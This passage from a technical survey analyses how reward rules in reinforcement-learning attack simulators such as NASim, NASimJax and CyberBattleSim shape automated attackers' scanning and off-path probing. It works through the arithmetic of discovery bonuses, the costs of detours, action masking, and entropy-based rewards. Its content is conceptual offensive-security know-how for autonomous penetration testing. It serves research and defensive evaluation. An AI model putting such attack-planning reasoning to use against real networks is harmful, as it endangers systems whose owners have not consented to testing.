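These repeated actions are the paper's only evidence about how much the attacker scans, and the evidence is indirect because Schwartz and colleagues do not separate scans from exploits. On the single host, a port scan carries the same penalty as an exploit, and a failed exploit also gives information, so many of the repeats may have been exploits. On the office network, none of them could have been scans. Neither experiment could have shown the attacker probing machines off its path, because one has a single host and the other has two machines, both on the way to the data. The results support the claim that an attacker expecting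 change repeats actions against machines it already needs. In the model, the attacker also has a clear reason to repeat scans, but the claim that it would scan more hosts is only an inference.

On a larger network, decay could even lead the attacker to scan fewer hosts at a time. In the one-way example with d = 0.05, a service seen fifty steps ago has only an 8% chance of still being there. Surveying every host in advance is then largely wasted, and the attacker does better to scan each host just before attacking it.

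*Evaluating Deception and Moving Target Defense with Network Attack Simulation* (Reti, Elzer and colleagues, 2023) modifies NASim so that hosts change addresses at regular intervals. This is a form of moving target defence, which aims to make an attacker's information out of date by the time of the attack (*A Survey of Moving Target Defenses for Network Security*, 2019). The paper's "careful" attacker scans every host before attacking and starts again after the addresses change. Its "standard" attacker finds the hosts, then scans and attacks them one at a time. With no defences, both typically needed about 100 steps to win. When addresses changed every 25 steps, the careful attacker never won, because even with ten hosts its three scans per host take 30 steps. The standard attacker did best at every interval. Both attackers followed fixed scripts, so the experiment shows that rescanning every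 host works badly here, but doesn't show whether an agent would choose to do it.

Changing addresses gives an attacker a reason to search widely again, because its target could now be anywhere in the subnet. *BALLAST* (2026), a study of defences for industrial control systems, describes an attacker looking for seven live hosts among 32 addresses. When the addresses were fixed, it found all seven in 12.4 seconds and had no need to search further. If the addresses then change, the attacker has to sweep again and will reach machines it does not want, but they are mostly the same machines as before. Moving the intrusion detectors has a similar effect. In *A Receding-Horizon MDP Approach for Performance Evaluation of Moving Target Defense* (2020), the attacker repeatedly checks where the detectors are before planning its next moves. The planning method includes that step, so this is not evidence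 that an agent would choose to take it.

Repeated scanning can add a lot of time to an attack even when the attacker never leaves its path. *MTD-Playground* (Farhad, Tahera and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that pass from a web server to an application server and then to a database, while the defender keeps changing traffic routes. It estimates the attack's duration as the scanning time divided by the chance that a scan is still valid when the attacker uses it, plus the time to copy the data out. In one scenario, changing routes every 10 seconds reduced that chance to 20%, which means five rounds of scanning on average. The estimated duration rose to 311 seconds, compared with 43 to 63 seconds across the scenarios without the defence. All the additional scanning covers the same three machines. The formula assumes that the attacker will rescan when a scan is no longer valid.

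A test of breadth needs a network with many hosts that the attacker could ignore. *DYNAS* (Hassan, Islam and colleagues, 2026) comes closer with a simulator that has 83 hosts in one scenario, 39 of them sensitive. In its hardest setting, services can temporarily disappear, and scans give wrong results 1.5% to 7% of the time, depending on the type. These errors give the attacker a separate reason to rescan a host, even if nothing on it has changed.

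Hassan and colleagues report captures and episode lengths but not scan counts, so their results give only a rough idea of how much the agents scanned. With the defences off, their own agent captured about 36 sensitive hosts in 103 steps. Scanning every host twice would have taken 166 steps, so it did not do that. With the defences on, after training that introduced them gradually, it captured about 30 hosts in 113 steps on the large reference network, or 3.7 steps per capture instead of 2.9. Repeated scans could explain the increase, but so could failed exploits and actions that timed out. The much higher returns in the defended test suggest that the reward settings also differed.

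Each host in the simulator also has a detection level, which Schwartz and colleagues' constant d leaves out. The level builds up during the attack, and once it passes a threshold the defender may isolate the host, patch it or monitor it more closely. If scans add to that level, an agent has a reason to scan less even as its information goes out of date.

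## NASim: a reward for every host discovered

Unlike the planning models covered so far, the Network Attack Simulator (NASim) rewards the attacker for finding something out. Jonathon Schwartz and Hanna Kurniawati, who also worked on the information-decay model, released it in 2019 as a fast test bed for learning and planning agents. It grew out of the simulator in Schwartz's 2018 thesis, where the reward came from the value of the machines on the network. By version 0.7, according to the release notes in *Welcome to Network Attack Simulator's documentation!*, agents also earned a reward for discovering a host. NASim's random network generator draws heavily on Sarraute and colleagues' 2012 paper, according to the *Scenario Generation Explanation* in its documentation, but the discovery reward is NASim's addition.

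NASimJax is a 2026 rewrite of NASim that runs entirely on graphics processors. Simon and colleagues measured up to 1.6 million training steps per second, about 100 times as fast as the original. That speed let them train agents on networks of up to 40 hosts, whereas earlier work with these simulators had mostly stopped at 8 or 16. NASimJax can also generate a new random network for every episode, so an agent cannot succeed by memorising one layout.

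### The reward rule

In NASimJax, the reward for an action a is

r = −cost(a) + V_d × n + V_h

Here n is the number of hosts that a successful subnet scan finds for the first time, and V_d is the discovery bonus, which the agent receives once per host. V_h is the value of a sensitive host, which the agent receives only when a privilege escalation gives it full control. Scans that show what a host runs earn no reward, so they can only benefit the agent by improving its later attacks.

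NASim follows the same pattern with different numbers. The table compares NASim's *Scenario Generator* defaults with the settings Simon and colleagues used in all their experiments.

| Setting | NASim default | NASimJax |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of any scan | 1 | 1 |
| Cost of an exploit or privilege escalation | 1 | 3 |
| Bonus for each host discovered | 1 | 1 |
| Value of an ordinary host | 1 | None |
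| Value of a sensitive host | 10 | 50 |

The discovery bonus is 1 per host in both NASim and NASimJax, but a target is worth 10 at NASim's defaults and 50 in NASimJax. Discovering every host on a 40-host network would therefore earn at most 40, which equals four targets in NASim but less than one in NASimJax, where a network of that size has six targets on average.

During training, Simon and colleagues also divide each reward by the total value of the targets on the network, so that networks with many targets do not dominate the learning. Costs and bonuses shrink by the same factor, so the trade-off between them does not change.

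### Scanning from a host the agent already controls

The following calculations are arithmetic from the published settings, and nobody has checked them against what trained agents do. In NASimJax, a subnet scan that finds k new hosts earns k and costs 1, for a net gain of k − 1. It also delays every later reward by one step. Suppose the agent is one action away from capturing its last target. At a discount factor of 0.99, waiting a step costs 50 × (1 − 0.99) = 0.5. At 0.995 it costs 0.25. (Simon and colleagues used the lower factor for PQN, a second learning algorithm, on the larger networks.)

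A scan that finds one host therefore slightly lowers the agent's return, because the bonus only offsets the scan's penalty and the agent takes the target one step later. A scan that finds two hosts raises the return by 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, or by 0.75 at the higher discount factor, even if neither host helps the agent reach the target. The agent does better to run that scan before taking the target.

This result does not depend on the agent's uncertainty about the network. The simulator rewards the first discovery of a host whether or not the agent could have predicted it, so an agent that already knew the whole network would still gain from the scan.

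The delay matters more when several targets remain, since the scan postpones all of them. When the agent is about to capture six targets, the delay could reduce its discounted return by up to 1.5 at a discount factor of 0.995, which is more than it gains from a scan that finds two hosts. An agent with perfect foresight would leave its least productive scans until late in the attack, but it would still make them before capturing the last target, because that capture ends the episode and any remaining bonuses are lost. In NASimJax the agent cannot tell which capture will be the last, so it has some reason not to wait too long.

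On the five-host network from the NASim documentation, a bonus of 1 per discovered host would barely change the agent's behavior. All three subnets connect to one another, so a single scan from the public-facing server reveals the other four hosts, for a net reward of 3. The agent needs that scan anyway to find its targets, and later scans can't find anything new. The bonus diverts the agent from its targets only on a network with hosts it wouldn't discover on the way to them.

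### Breaking into another host in order to scan from it

A subnet scan from a host that the agent does not yet control incurs a much larger penalty, because the agent has to capture the host first. In NASimJax, the penalties are 3 for scanning the host's services, operating system and processes, 3 for the exploit, 3 for the privilege escalation and 1 for the subnet scan itself, for a total of 10. If the host is not a target, the bonus alone outweighs this total only when the scan finds more than ten new hosts. The six steps also delay later rewards. If the agent is otherwise one action away from a final target, discounting raises the minimum from 11 new hosts to 12 at a discount factor of 0.995, and to 14 at 0.99.

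Few scans would find as many as eleven hosts. Simon and colleagues divide their 40-host networks into 16 subnets, so an average subnet has fewer than three hosts. A scan reveals the hosts in its own subnet and in any connected ones, and it would normally have to reveal at least four new subnets to find eleven.

Shorter detours may be possible. By default, a subnet scan in NASim requires only user access, the limited kind that an exploit normally gives, according to the *Actions* page. The agent can then skip the escalation and the process scan, which looks for a way to escalate, reducing the cost to 6. Simon and colleagues write only that a subnet scan needs "sufficient privileges" on the host, so the shorter detour may not work in NASimJax. An agent that already knows which exploit will work can skip the other two scans as well.

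More generally, a detour with total action cost C yields a net gain in reward when V_d × k + v > C, where v is the reward for taking full control of the ordinary host. The table gives the smallest number of new hosts needed to meet this condition. It leaves out the delay and assumes that every action succeeds.

| Detour | Cost | Bonus of 1 | Bonus of 2 | Bonus of 5 | Bonus of 1, ordinary host worth 5 |
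|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three host scans, exploit, escalation, subnet scan | 10 | 11 | 6 | 3 | 6 |
| Exploit, escalation, subnet scan | 7 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 3 |
| Two host scans, exploit, subnet scan | 6 | 7 | 4 | 2 | 7 |
| Exploit, subnet scan | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 |

With a bonus of 5, even the full detour yields a net gain if it opens up one or two ordinary-sized subnets. The agent must take full control of an ordinary host to collect any value placed on it, so such a value makes no difference to the two detours that stop at limited access. A value above 9 would by itself outweigh the host scans, the exploit and the escalation, and the agent would have reason to capture every vulnerable host it could reach, with or without a subnet scan. The fixed reward per machine that Sarraute and colleagues proposed in 2011 has the same effect if it is large enough.

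Under NASim's defaults, a detour needs to reveal fewer new hosts to be worthwhile. The full sequence has an action cost of 6 and returns 1 for the captured host, so it needs six new hosts instead of eleven. An exploit followed directly by a subnet scan has an action cost of 2 and needs three. An agent trained with these defaults therefore has a stronger incentive to leave the target path than one trained on NASimJax, although the discovery bonus is 1 in both.

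These thresholds apply to a host that the agent knows is worthless in itself. On the 26- and 40-host networks, each host has a 15% chance of being a target, so an unexamined host is worth 7.5 on average before costs. An agent that does not know where its targets are therefore has a much stronger reason to break into a new host than a bonus of 1. Both simulators limit the effort an agent wastes on a worthless host. NASimJax shows whether a host is sensitive after a successful exploit. Since version 0.9, NASim has shown a host's value as soon as the agent gains any access, so the agent can decide whether full control is worth the time.

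### Access gates and action masking

Some scanning would happen without any bonus, because the rules require it. An access gate is a rule that an agent must find or control one host before it can scan or attack others. One such gate is the access that a subnet scan needs, and another is that a remote scan or exploit needs a controlled host that can reach the target. In NASimJax the internet connects only to the public-facing subnet, so an agent whose targets lie deeper has to break in there and scan outwards.

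The gates in NASim hide less than they seem to, because the agent chooses from a fixed list of actions that includes every host's address, even when the rest of the network is hidden. NASim's *Sim-to-Real Gap Considerations* explains that the list is fixed because standard neural networks need a fixed number of outputs. The agent can therefore tell the number of hosts and their addresses from the start, so a subnet scan makes hosts available to it more than it reveals that they exist. The same page acknowledges that a real tester may have to find the addresses.

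NASimJax enforces part of this with action masking. The agent's neural network scores every action, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. The mask sets the scores of invalid actions so low that their probability is practically zero. Simon and colleagues mask actions on hosts that the agent has not discovered or cannot reach. They don't mask actions that would fail for lack of privileges, because the agent can learn about those from its observations.

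In the experiments, each host has 16 possible actions: four scans, six exploits (one for each pairing of two operating systems with three services) and six escalations (one for each pairing of the same operating systems with three processes). A 40-host network therefore has 640 actions, nearly all of them masked at the start. Each discovery unlocks up to 16 more. The new host may be a target or offer another route if the planned one fails, so having more actions available can be useful even if the simulator gives no reward for discovery.

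It also makes the agent more likely to leave the target path. Early in training, an agent chooses more or less at random among its allowed (unmasked) actions. If it has found three hosts on the target path and ten others, a random choice of host will take it off the path ten times out of thirteen. It has to learn not to do this during training. Simon and colleagues list the larger number of unmasked actions as one of two reasons why networks with more reachable hosts are harder to learn.

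### Why scans are cheap and attacks are not

Simon and colleagues chose a value of 50 so that the reward for capturing a target would far outweigh the penalties for the actions. They describe the discovery bonus as a "mild incentive for exploration". They made the penalty for an attack three times that for a scan to discourage brute-force policies, which try one exploit after another without gathering information first.

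The cost ratio works as intended in the simple case where a perfect scan informs a single exploit. For a host that the agent would attack anyway, the scan saves at most (1 − p)c in expectation, where p is the exploit's chance of working and c is its cost. At NASim's defaults, the scan and the exploit each cost 1, so the scan can never save more than it costs. With the exploit at 3 and the scan still at 1, the scan is worthwhile whenever the exploit would fail more than one time in three. The ratio therefore encourages the agent to scan hosts it already wants to attack before attacking them, but gives it no reason to scan others.

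The masking in NASimJax works against this purpose. Besides masking actions on undiscovered hosts, Simon and colleagues mask every exploit that does not match the host's operating system and services, and every escalation that does not match its operating system and processes. Even an agent that has never scanned a host can then choose only attacks that fit it. Scanning the host's software therefore cannot prevent any wrong guesses and has no value at any cost ratio. The agent's observations still omit the unscanned software, but its list of permitted actions already depends on that software.

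This also makes the lower-cost detours in the table available without guesswork. An exploit and a subnet scan cost 4 if limited access is enough, and 7 with an escalation. The corresponding minimums are five and eight new hosts, or roughly two to three new subnets. Finding that many hosts at once will still be uncommon on sparsely connected networks, but it is much more likely than finding eleven. Some ordinary hosts cannot be used for a detour because they have no vulnerable service, although the generator guarantees at least one host with a vulnerable service in every subnet.

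### Results on networks of 16 to 40 hosts

Simon and colleagues judge their agents by solve rate, the share of test networks on which the agent captures every target within the step limit. The limit is 300 steps for networks of 16 and 26 hosts and 500 for networks of 40. An earlier version of their paper compared plain masking with a two-stage method that chooses a host first and then an action on that host. Both methods solved close to 90% of the 16-host networks. On 26 hosts, the two-stage method solved 82% and plain masking 66%. On 40 hosts, they solved 42% and 14%, even after a billion training steps. The October 2026 revision compares PPO with PQN, which learns to estimate the long-run reward of each action. On 40 hosts, it reports solve rates of about 15% for PPO and 37% for PQN.

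Agents did better when they trained on sparse networks. Simon and colleagues varied the probability that one subnet connects to another, trained agents at three densities for each network size, and tested them at five. With 26 hosts, agents trained on the sparsest networks had the highest overall solve rate, and they kept their advantage on networks denser than any they had trained on. PPO with plain masking, given random networks at the highest density, averaged only 29%. Simon and colleagues attribute the difference to an implicit curriculum: sparse networks have fewer reachable hosts and shorter attacks, so the agent learns to finish an attack before it meets long ones.

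Sparse networks also contain fewer hosts to ignore, so an agent trained on them gets less practice at leaving irrelevant machines alone. It might scan too much on a dense network and still capture its targets. The solve rate would not reveal the extra scanning because, as Simon and colleagues acknowledge, it does not measure how efficient or stealthy an attack is.

An agent can solve a network and still earn a lower return than it would by doing nothing. Suppose an agent on a 40-host network scans every host for its services, operating system and processes, captures every host, and runs one subnet scan in each of the 15 subnets besides the internet. If nothing fails, this takes 215 steps, well under the limit of 500, and the action costs total 375. If the network has six targets and the agent happens to capture the last of them at the very end, it earns 340 from targets and bonuses, for a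 return of −35. This attack would still count as a success in the solve rate.

NASim's *Environment* documents a function that calculates the smallest number of hosts an agent must pass through to reach all the sensitive ones. Comparing this with the number of hosts the agent scanned or attacked would measure off-path probing more directly. Training otherwise identical agents with and without the discovery bonus would then show how much of this probing the bonus causes. Simon and colleagues kept the bonus at 1 throughout, so their results cannot separate its effect from that of the access gates or the unknown targets.

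### Learned, random and brute-force attackers

Action counts are available for a much smaller network. In *Hacking Distributed Energy Resource Power Plant Infrastructure using Reinforcement Learning*, a 2026 paper from Sandia National Laboratories, Fragkos and Jones used NASim to model the control network of a solar power plant. The network has five hosts: a public-facing server, a controller, and three sensitive devices in a subnet that the attacker can reach only through the controller. Fragkos and Jones trained agents with two algorithms, DQN and Deep SARSA, on three separate tasks. They compared these agents with a random attacker and a brute-force attacker, which tries every possible action in order.

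| Task | Learned agents | Random | Brute force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discover hosts with a subnet scan | 2 actions | 12 | 52 |
| Scan the services and processes of three devices | 22 to 28 | Over 200 | Over 200 |
| Gain full control of three devices | Within 25 | Over 400 | About 188 |

Training clearly eliminated many useless actions. The brute-force attacker needed 52 actions for a single subnet scan, about one pass through its list of 50. But Fragkos and Jones tested each agent on the network where it had trained, so the agents could have memorized the layout. This may be why hiding the network made so little difference on the second task. DQN needed 28 actions with the network hidden and 25 with it visible, and Deep SARSA needed 23 and 22.

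The rewards were also much larger than NASim's mild bonus. Fragkos and Jones gave a reward of 50 for a successful service or process scan and 100 for a privilege escalation. In the second task, the agent's goal was to scan the three devices, with a penalty of 1 per scan, so its scans there are not evidence of curiosity about anything else.

Agents with a scanning task also launched between 6 and 11 exploits per run. Many of these were probably necessary, although they surprised Fragkos and Jones, who describe them as unnecessary. A process scan needs user access to the host by default, so an agent that scans processes on all three devices has to break into the server, the controller and then each device. That takes at least five successful exploits, or about six attempts on average at the study's success rates of 90% for the server and controller and 80% for the devices. Deep SARSA made exactly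 six attempts when it could see the network. The other runs had 9 to 11, and only their additional attempts look like waste or bad luck.

The three devices are the targets, and agents can reach them only through the server and the controller, so all five hosts on the network are on the target path. The counts therefore cannot show whether any of these agents would probe machines that it did not need.

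## CyberBattleSim: discovery as one rewarded step in a sequence

In NASim, an agent finds new hosts with a scan made for that purpose. CyberBattleSim, an open-source simulator from 2021, has no such scan. Microsoft's *Gamifying machine learning for stronger security and AI models* (2021) presents it as a model of what happens after a break-in. The attacker starts with control of one machine, or node, sees nothing else of the network, and learns about other nodes from what its attacks turn up. It has three kinds of action:

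- A local attack uses a weakness on a node that the agent controls. It may reveal other nodes, or credentials (such as passwords) for them.
- A remote attack uses a weakness on another node that the agent has discovered, and can reveal the same things.
- A connection uses a credential to take over a discovered node.

According to *Incorporating Deception into CyberBattleSim for Autonomous Defense* (Walter, Ferguson-Walter and Ridley, 2021), an agent can connect to a node only after discovering it and finding a matching credential, and it must also choose the right port. Microsoft's *graph_wrapper.py* keeps the agent's map, which contains only the nodes found so far, whereas NASim's fixed list of actions reveals every address at the start.

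### What earns a reward

Microsoft's announcement describes the reward as the value of a node, with a database server worth more than a test machine. The calculation has more to it than that. According to Kunz, Fisher and colleagues (2023), in *A Multiagent CyberBattleSim for RL Cyber Operation Agents*, it also depends on the type of action and its result. Terranova, Lahmadi and Chrisment (2024), in *Leveraging Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cyber-Attack Paths Prediction*, give a full formula, which they based on CyberBattleSim's:

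R = 5 × (value of nodes captured) + 5 × (nodes discovered) + 3 × (credentials discovered) + 7 × (first success) − cost − penalty

Terranova and colleagues chose the coefficients themselves. A search that reveals two nodes and a password for each, and is succeeding for the first time, earns 10 + 6 + 7 = 23 before costs. They gave nodes random values between 0 and 100, so capturing a node earns far more, 250 on average if those values were drawn uniformly.

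The agent earns a reward for discovering a given node only once per episode, because Microsoft's code counts only the nodes newly added to the map at each step. The agent also receives the bonus for a first success only once, and repeating an action can bring a penalty. The formula does not specify whether an agent that loses a node to a defender and retakes it earns the node's value again.

Capturing an average node earns 50 times as much as discovering one, the same ratio as between a target and a discovered host in NASimJax. But almost every node has a value here, whereas only targets do in NASimJax. *Unveiling the Black Box* (2025) gives typical values of 100 for a domain controller, the server that manages a Windows network's accounts, and 10 for a workstation. With Terranova and colleagues' coefficients, capturing a workstation of that value would earn 50, ten times the bonus for discovering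 it. The agent therefore has a reason to spread through the network even without a discovery bonus, as it does with Sarraute and colleagues' fixed reward per machine.

The agent may also have little reason to limit its reconnaissance. Walter and colleagues found no negative rewards in the simulator's capture-the-flag example, so a useless action there only wasted the agent's time. They added penalties of 1 for each exploit, 10 for a wrong password and 100 for touching a decoy, a fake node that triggers an alarm. Their new reward table has no separate entry for discovering a node, but it gives 50 for a successful exploit, which is how the agent discovers nodes.

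Walter and colleagues also measured the share of attackers' actions that targeted fake nodes, which rose as they added more fakes. This is close to a measure of off-path probing, but because the fakes were copies of real nodes, it mainly shows how often the agents mistook them for real ones. None of the real nodes was off the path, because the best route the researchers could infer runs through all nine.

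Microsoft's own benchmark has the same limitation, because it counts how many actions an agent uses to capture the whole network. On a toy example, the best strategy takes about 20 actions, and a person playing for the first time takes about 50.

### A machine that tracks the stage of the attack

A reward machine is a small automaton that runs alongside the simulator. It has one state for each stage of the task and moves between states when certain events occur. Each move can carry its own reward, so the same event may earn a reward at one stage and none at another. Li, Dai and Yan (2024) built two reward machines for CyberBattleSim in *Knowledge-Informed Auto-Penetration Testing Based on Reinforcement Learning with Reward Machine*.

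The first has three working stages and an end state:

1. **Find a credential.** The machine waits here until the agent finds a new one, then moves to stage 2.
2. **Connect to a new node.** A successful connection leads to stage 3. If the agent runs out of credentials first, the machine returns to stage 1.
3. **Raise privileges on that node.** Success earns 1, or 10 if it completes the attack, which ends the run. Otherwise the machine goes back to stage 2 if the agent has unused credentials, and to stage 1 if it has none.

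The second machine adds a stage before these, in which the agent must find a new node. An action that reveals both a node and a credential completes both stages at once. If a capture leaves the agent with no unused credentials, this machine returns to the search for a new node instead of the search for a credential.

The rewards are the same in both machines, and Li and colleagues describe none for finding a node or a credential. The second machine therefore requires discovery without rewarding it, and discovery is valuable to the agent only because of the captures that follow.

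Li and colleagues run a scan automatically after every action, so the agent does not control scanning in the ordinary sense. It explores almost entirely by choosing which nodes to attack.

### Results on two networks

Li and colleagues compared two learning algorithms. DQN trains one neural network to estimate the long-run reward of each action. DQRM trains a separate network for each stage of a reward machine, so the agent can behave differently when it is looking for credentials and when it is using them. They paired each algorithm with each reward machine, trained the four agents for 100 episodes and tested them for 50, with at most 1,500 actions per episode.

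One network was a chain, where the agent had to capture every node to reach a flag at the end. The other was the capture-the-flag network, a mesh with four flags, only two of which the agent could capture. The table gives the number of actions per episode, as means for the chain and medians for the mesh.

| Agent | Chain, training | Chain, test | Mesh, training | Mesh, test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
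| DQRM, first machine | 186 | 23 | 225 | 206 |
| DQRM, second machine | 104 | 21 | 235 | 211 |
| DQN, first machine | 375 | 30 | 310 | 336 |
| DQN, second machine | 218 | 767 | 276 | 305 |

Tracking the stage clearly helped. DQRM needed about half as many actions as DQN while training on the chain, and it stayed ahead on the mesh. Oddly, DQN needed 767 actions with the second machine, after averaging 218 in training. Random moves made up 30% of its training actions, and they may have got it out of loops that it later got stuck in.

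Li and colleagues also conclude that the second machine is better than the first because it includes node discovery as a subtask. The training results on the chain support this conclusion, but the evidence on the mesh is weak. There, DQRM's mean number of test actions was lower with the second machine (295 against 329), but its median was slightly higher.

Li and colleagues report only rewards and numbers of actions, which don't measure how much of the network an agent explored. The chain had nothing to explore off the path. In the mesh, an agent could waste effort on the two flags it cannot capture, but attacks on those nodes can also reveal other nodes, so the number of actions doesn't distinguish wasted attacks from useful ones.

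### Two ways to reward discovery on five nodes

A reward machine could also reward discovery. A made-up example shows how that would differ from a bonus for every node discovered. The agent controls node A, and its goal is to capture node T, which is worth 10. Searching A reveals node B and its password, and searching B reveals T and its password. A sweep from A would reveal two more nodes, X and Y, which the agent knows are worthless. Actions carry no direct penalty, capturing B earns no reward, and the discount factor is 0.9, as in Li and colleagues' experiments.

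The agent has just searched A and found B, so it can now capture B, search it and capture T. If each discovery earns 1, this plan is worth 0 + 0.9 × 1 + 0.81 × 10 = 9. Sweeping first earns 2 for X and Y and delays the plan by one step, for a total of 2 + 0.9 × 9 = 10.1.

Now suppose a discovery earns 1 only if it moves the attack to its next stage. Finding B completed the stage of finding a node, and the current stage is to capture B. Finding X and Y earns nothing, so the sweep only delays the plan.

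| Reward for discovery | Continue to B | Sweep first | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.1 | 7.3 | Continue |
| 1 for every node | 9 | 10.1 | Sweep |
| 1 for a node that completes the current stage | 9 | 8.1 | Continue |

Only the bonus for every node gives the agent a reason to keep exploring once it knows the next step. A small bonus is enough. The sweep is worthwhile here if the bonus exceeds about 0.42 per node, or about 0.05 with a discount factor of 0.99.

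The stage bonus is less selective before the agent has found B, because any new node would complete the first stage. The sweep therefore earns the same 1 as the search that finds B. The search is still the better first move, worth 9.1 against the sweep's 8.3, because it leads to T sooner. But the difference comes only from rewards several steps later, and an agent in training would have to discover it by trial and error.

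A stage that requires a discovery can cause exploration even if the stage carries no reward. Suppose that searching A had revealed T as well as B, but that T's password is still on B. Once the agent has captured B, it has no unused credentials, so Li and colleagues' second machine requires it to discover a new node next. T doesn't count, because the agent has already discovered it. If the agent finds T's password and captures T, the machine stays at the same stage and the capture earns nothing. To earn the 10, the agent has to sweep for X and Y first, then search B and then take T. The first machine would reward the direct route, because after B it requires only a credential.

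That follows from the rules as Li and colleagues describe them, but they don't report it happening. They point out that a new credential usually comes with a new node, in which case the second machine moves on without a detour. The problem arises when an agent discovers a node long before it can get into it.

### Training on many networks

In 2021, Microsoft tested whether an agent had just memorized its training network. It trained an agent on a network of size 4 and ran it on a network of size 10, and also did the reverse. The agent did well both times, but the networks shared the same structure.

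Terranova and colleagues went much further, using 500 networks of 50 to 100 nodes. During training they switched regularly between networks and started each episode from a random node. They also replaced the agent's view of the whole map with a description of one node it controls and one possible target, plus a few totals such as the number of nodes discovered. The size of the input no longer depends on the size of the network, but the agent has to use actions to switch its view from one node to another.

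They drew two graphs for each network. The discovery graph links node u to node v if a weakness on u reveals that v exists, and the access graph links u to v if a weakness on u reveals a working credential for v. The two graphs separate how easy a network is to map from how easy it is to take over, since a network can be easy to map but hard to take over.

They also measured coverage, which Li and colleagues did not. The results below are averages for their best agent, which was trained with PPO and tested on networks it had not seen in training.

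| Measure | 500 actions | 1,000 actions | 1,500 actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Links in the access graph discovered | 61% | 74% | 80% |
| Reachable nodes captured | 59% | 65% | 69% |
| Fewest actions needed, as a share of actions taken | 28% | 21% | 18% |

Between 500 and 1,500 actions, the share of links discovered rose by 19 percentage points, while the share of nodes captured rose by 10. An agent needs only one working route into each node, so some of the links it found late were probably spare routes to nodes it had already captured. The agent therefore seems to have done more mapping than the captures required. This is weak evidence that it preferred mapping, because a single search can reveal several links at once, and the agent may have been looking for a way into nodes it had not yet captured.

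The agent was also supposed to cover the network, because Terranova and colleagues wanted to find attack paths without assuming what the attacker was after, which a defender rarely knows. An episode ended early only when the agent had captured every node within reach.

### Discovery as a goal of its own

C-CyberBattleSim, the continuous version, followed in 2025. According to *Scalable and Generalizable RL Agents for Attack Path Discovery* (2025), earlier agents needed retraining for each network because their inputs and outputs were fixed lists. The new version represents nodes and vulnerabilities as points in a continuous space, with similar ones close together, so one agent can work with networks and vulnerabilities it has not encountered before. Its training networks are also more realistic because, according to *Continuous CyberBattleSim* (2026), the generator uses real vulnerability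 statistics from Shodan, a search engine for internet-connected devices.

The formal model is still a POMDP in which the agent starts with one node. In C-CyberBattleSim's *POMDP Formulation*, an action has four parts: a node to act from, a target node, a vulnerability and the intended outcome. Two of the possible outcomes provide information. "Reconnaissance" finds other nodes, and "discovery" reveals hidden features of a node already found, such as its vulnerabilities. The agent thus has to choose between learning which machines exist and learning what they run, whereas attacks in the original simulator often revealed both.

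C-CyberBattleSim's *Threat Models and Reward Function* describes three goals a user can train an agent to pursue. Under Control, the agent tries to take over as many nodes as possible, and under Disruption, it tries to shut down as many as possible. Under Discovery, it tries to see the whole network and to collect and remove all the data. A Discovery episode ends only when the agent has found every reachable node, revealed its features and taken its data.

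Discovery is therefore a separate objective here, as well as a possible source of reward under the other two. The reward function has an adjustable coefficient for discovering nodes, a fixed reward for making a node's features visible, and a penalty for trying to reveal a node that is already visible. The documentation does not list reconnaissance among the priority outcomes for Control. If the discovery coefficient were zero under that goal, an agent would look for nodes only to capture them.

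Comparing agents trained for Control and for Discovery on the same networks would show how much extra mapping the Discovery goal produces. Because all three goals cover every node the agent can reach and affect, the comparison would not measure how far an agent goes beyond a narrow target.

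## NIG-AP and surveillance routes: learning about the network as the goal

A discovery bonus depends on how many machines an agent finds. A designer can instead reward the agent for reducing its uncertainty about any aspect of the network. Zhou, Zang and colleagues (2019) took this approach in *NIG-AP*, short for "network information gain based automated attack planning". They wanted an attacker that starts with no knowledge of the network and finds every attack path through it, not just the best one.

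Zhou and colleagues object that classical planners need a complete description of the network and that POMDP planners need a partial one. The second point is true of Sarraute and colleagues' planner, which starts with a map of the network. Zhou and colleagues also write that POMDP planners assume software stays the same between tests. This is wrong for Sarraute and colleagues' planner, because its initial belief describes those changes.

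### Measuring uncertainty about a host

NIG-AP measures uncertainty by entropy, a standard measure of how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. The agent's knowledge of a host consists of four lists of probabilities, for its operating system, applications, open ports and protection mechanisms. A host runs only one operating system, so those probabilities compete with one another. It can have many applications and open ports, so each of these is a separate yes-or-no question. The host's entropy is

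H = −Σᵢ pᵢ log pᵢ − Σₖ Σⱼ [pₖⱼ log pₖⱼ + (1 − pₖⱼ) log(1 − pₖⱼ)]

The first sum runs over the possible operating systems, and the double sum runs over every item j in each of the other three lists k. With base-2 logarithms, the unit is the bit. A yes-or-no question with even odds adds 1 bit, and one whose answer is already known adds 0.

Information gain is the entropy before an action minus the entropy after it, ΔH = H(before) − H(after). Zhou and colleagues distinguish three cases:

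- A scan narrows the possibilities, and the gain is the drop in entropy.
- An exploit captures the host, and the gain is all the entropy that was left, because the agent now knows everything about the host.
- The action changes nothing, and the gain is 0.

Suppose a host is equally likely to have any of four operating systems and the agent knows everything else about it. The host's entropy is −4 × ¼ × log₂ ¼ = 2 bits. A scan that identifies the operating system reduces this to 0, so the agent's reward is 2 bits. If the scan rules out two of the four instead, the reward is 1 bit. The reward is the same whether the host is the target, a step on the way to it or a dead end.

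A POMDP agent would not scan the dead end, because the value of information there is zero. In symbols, that value is

E[maxₐ Q(b′, a)] − maxₐ Q(b, a)

where Q(b, a) is the expected return from action a under belief b, and b′ is the belief after the observation. If the same action is best whatever the scan shows, the two terms are equal and the scan is worth nothing. In the attack system that dos Santos (2026) presents in *Calibrated Decision Models for Autonomous Penetration-Testing Harnesses*, the planner observes for as long as observing is worth more than attacking, and high entropy serves as the sign that it is. That sign is unreliable. In the earlier example with an exploit that costs 10 and earns 100, a perfect scan removes 0.47 bits of uncertainty both when the exploit has a 10% chance of working and when it has a 90% chance. The scan is worth 9 in the first case and 1 in the second.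 At 50% it removes a full bit and is worth 5.

Entropy also doesn't measure whether a result helps the attacker. In Sarraute and colleagues' example of eight equally likely configurations, finding the port open leaves six, a gain of 0.42 bits, while finding it closed leaves two, a gain of 2 bits. An agent rewarded for information would receive almost five times as much reward for finding the port closed, which means its attack cannot work.

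### When a scan increases uncertainty

Zhou and colleagues present a proof that no action can have a negative information gain. The proof assumes that every action makes likely possibilities more likely and unlikely ones less likely, which is not true when the result is surprising. Suppose the agent is 90% sure that a host runs Windows and 10% sure that it runs Linux, so the entropy is 0.47 bits. A scan that is right 90% of the time then points to Linux. By Bayes' rule, the two are now equally likely, so the entropy rises to 1 bit and the information gain is −0.53 bits.

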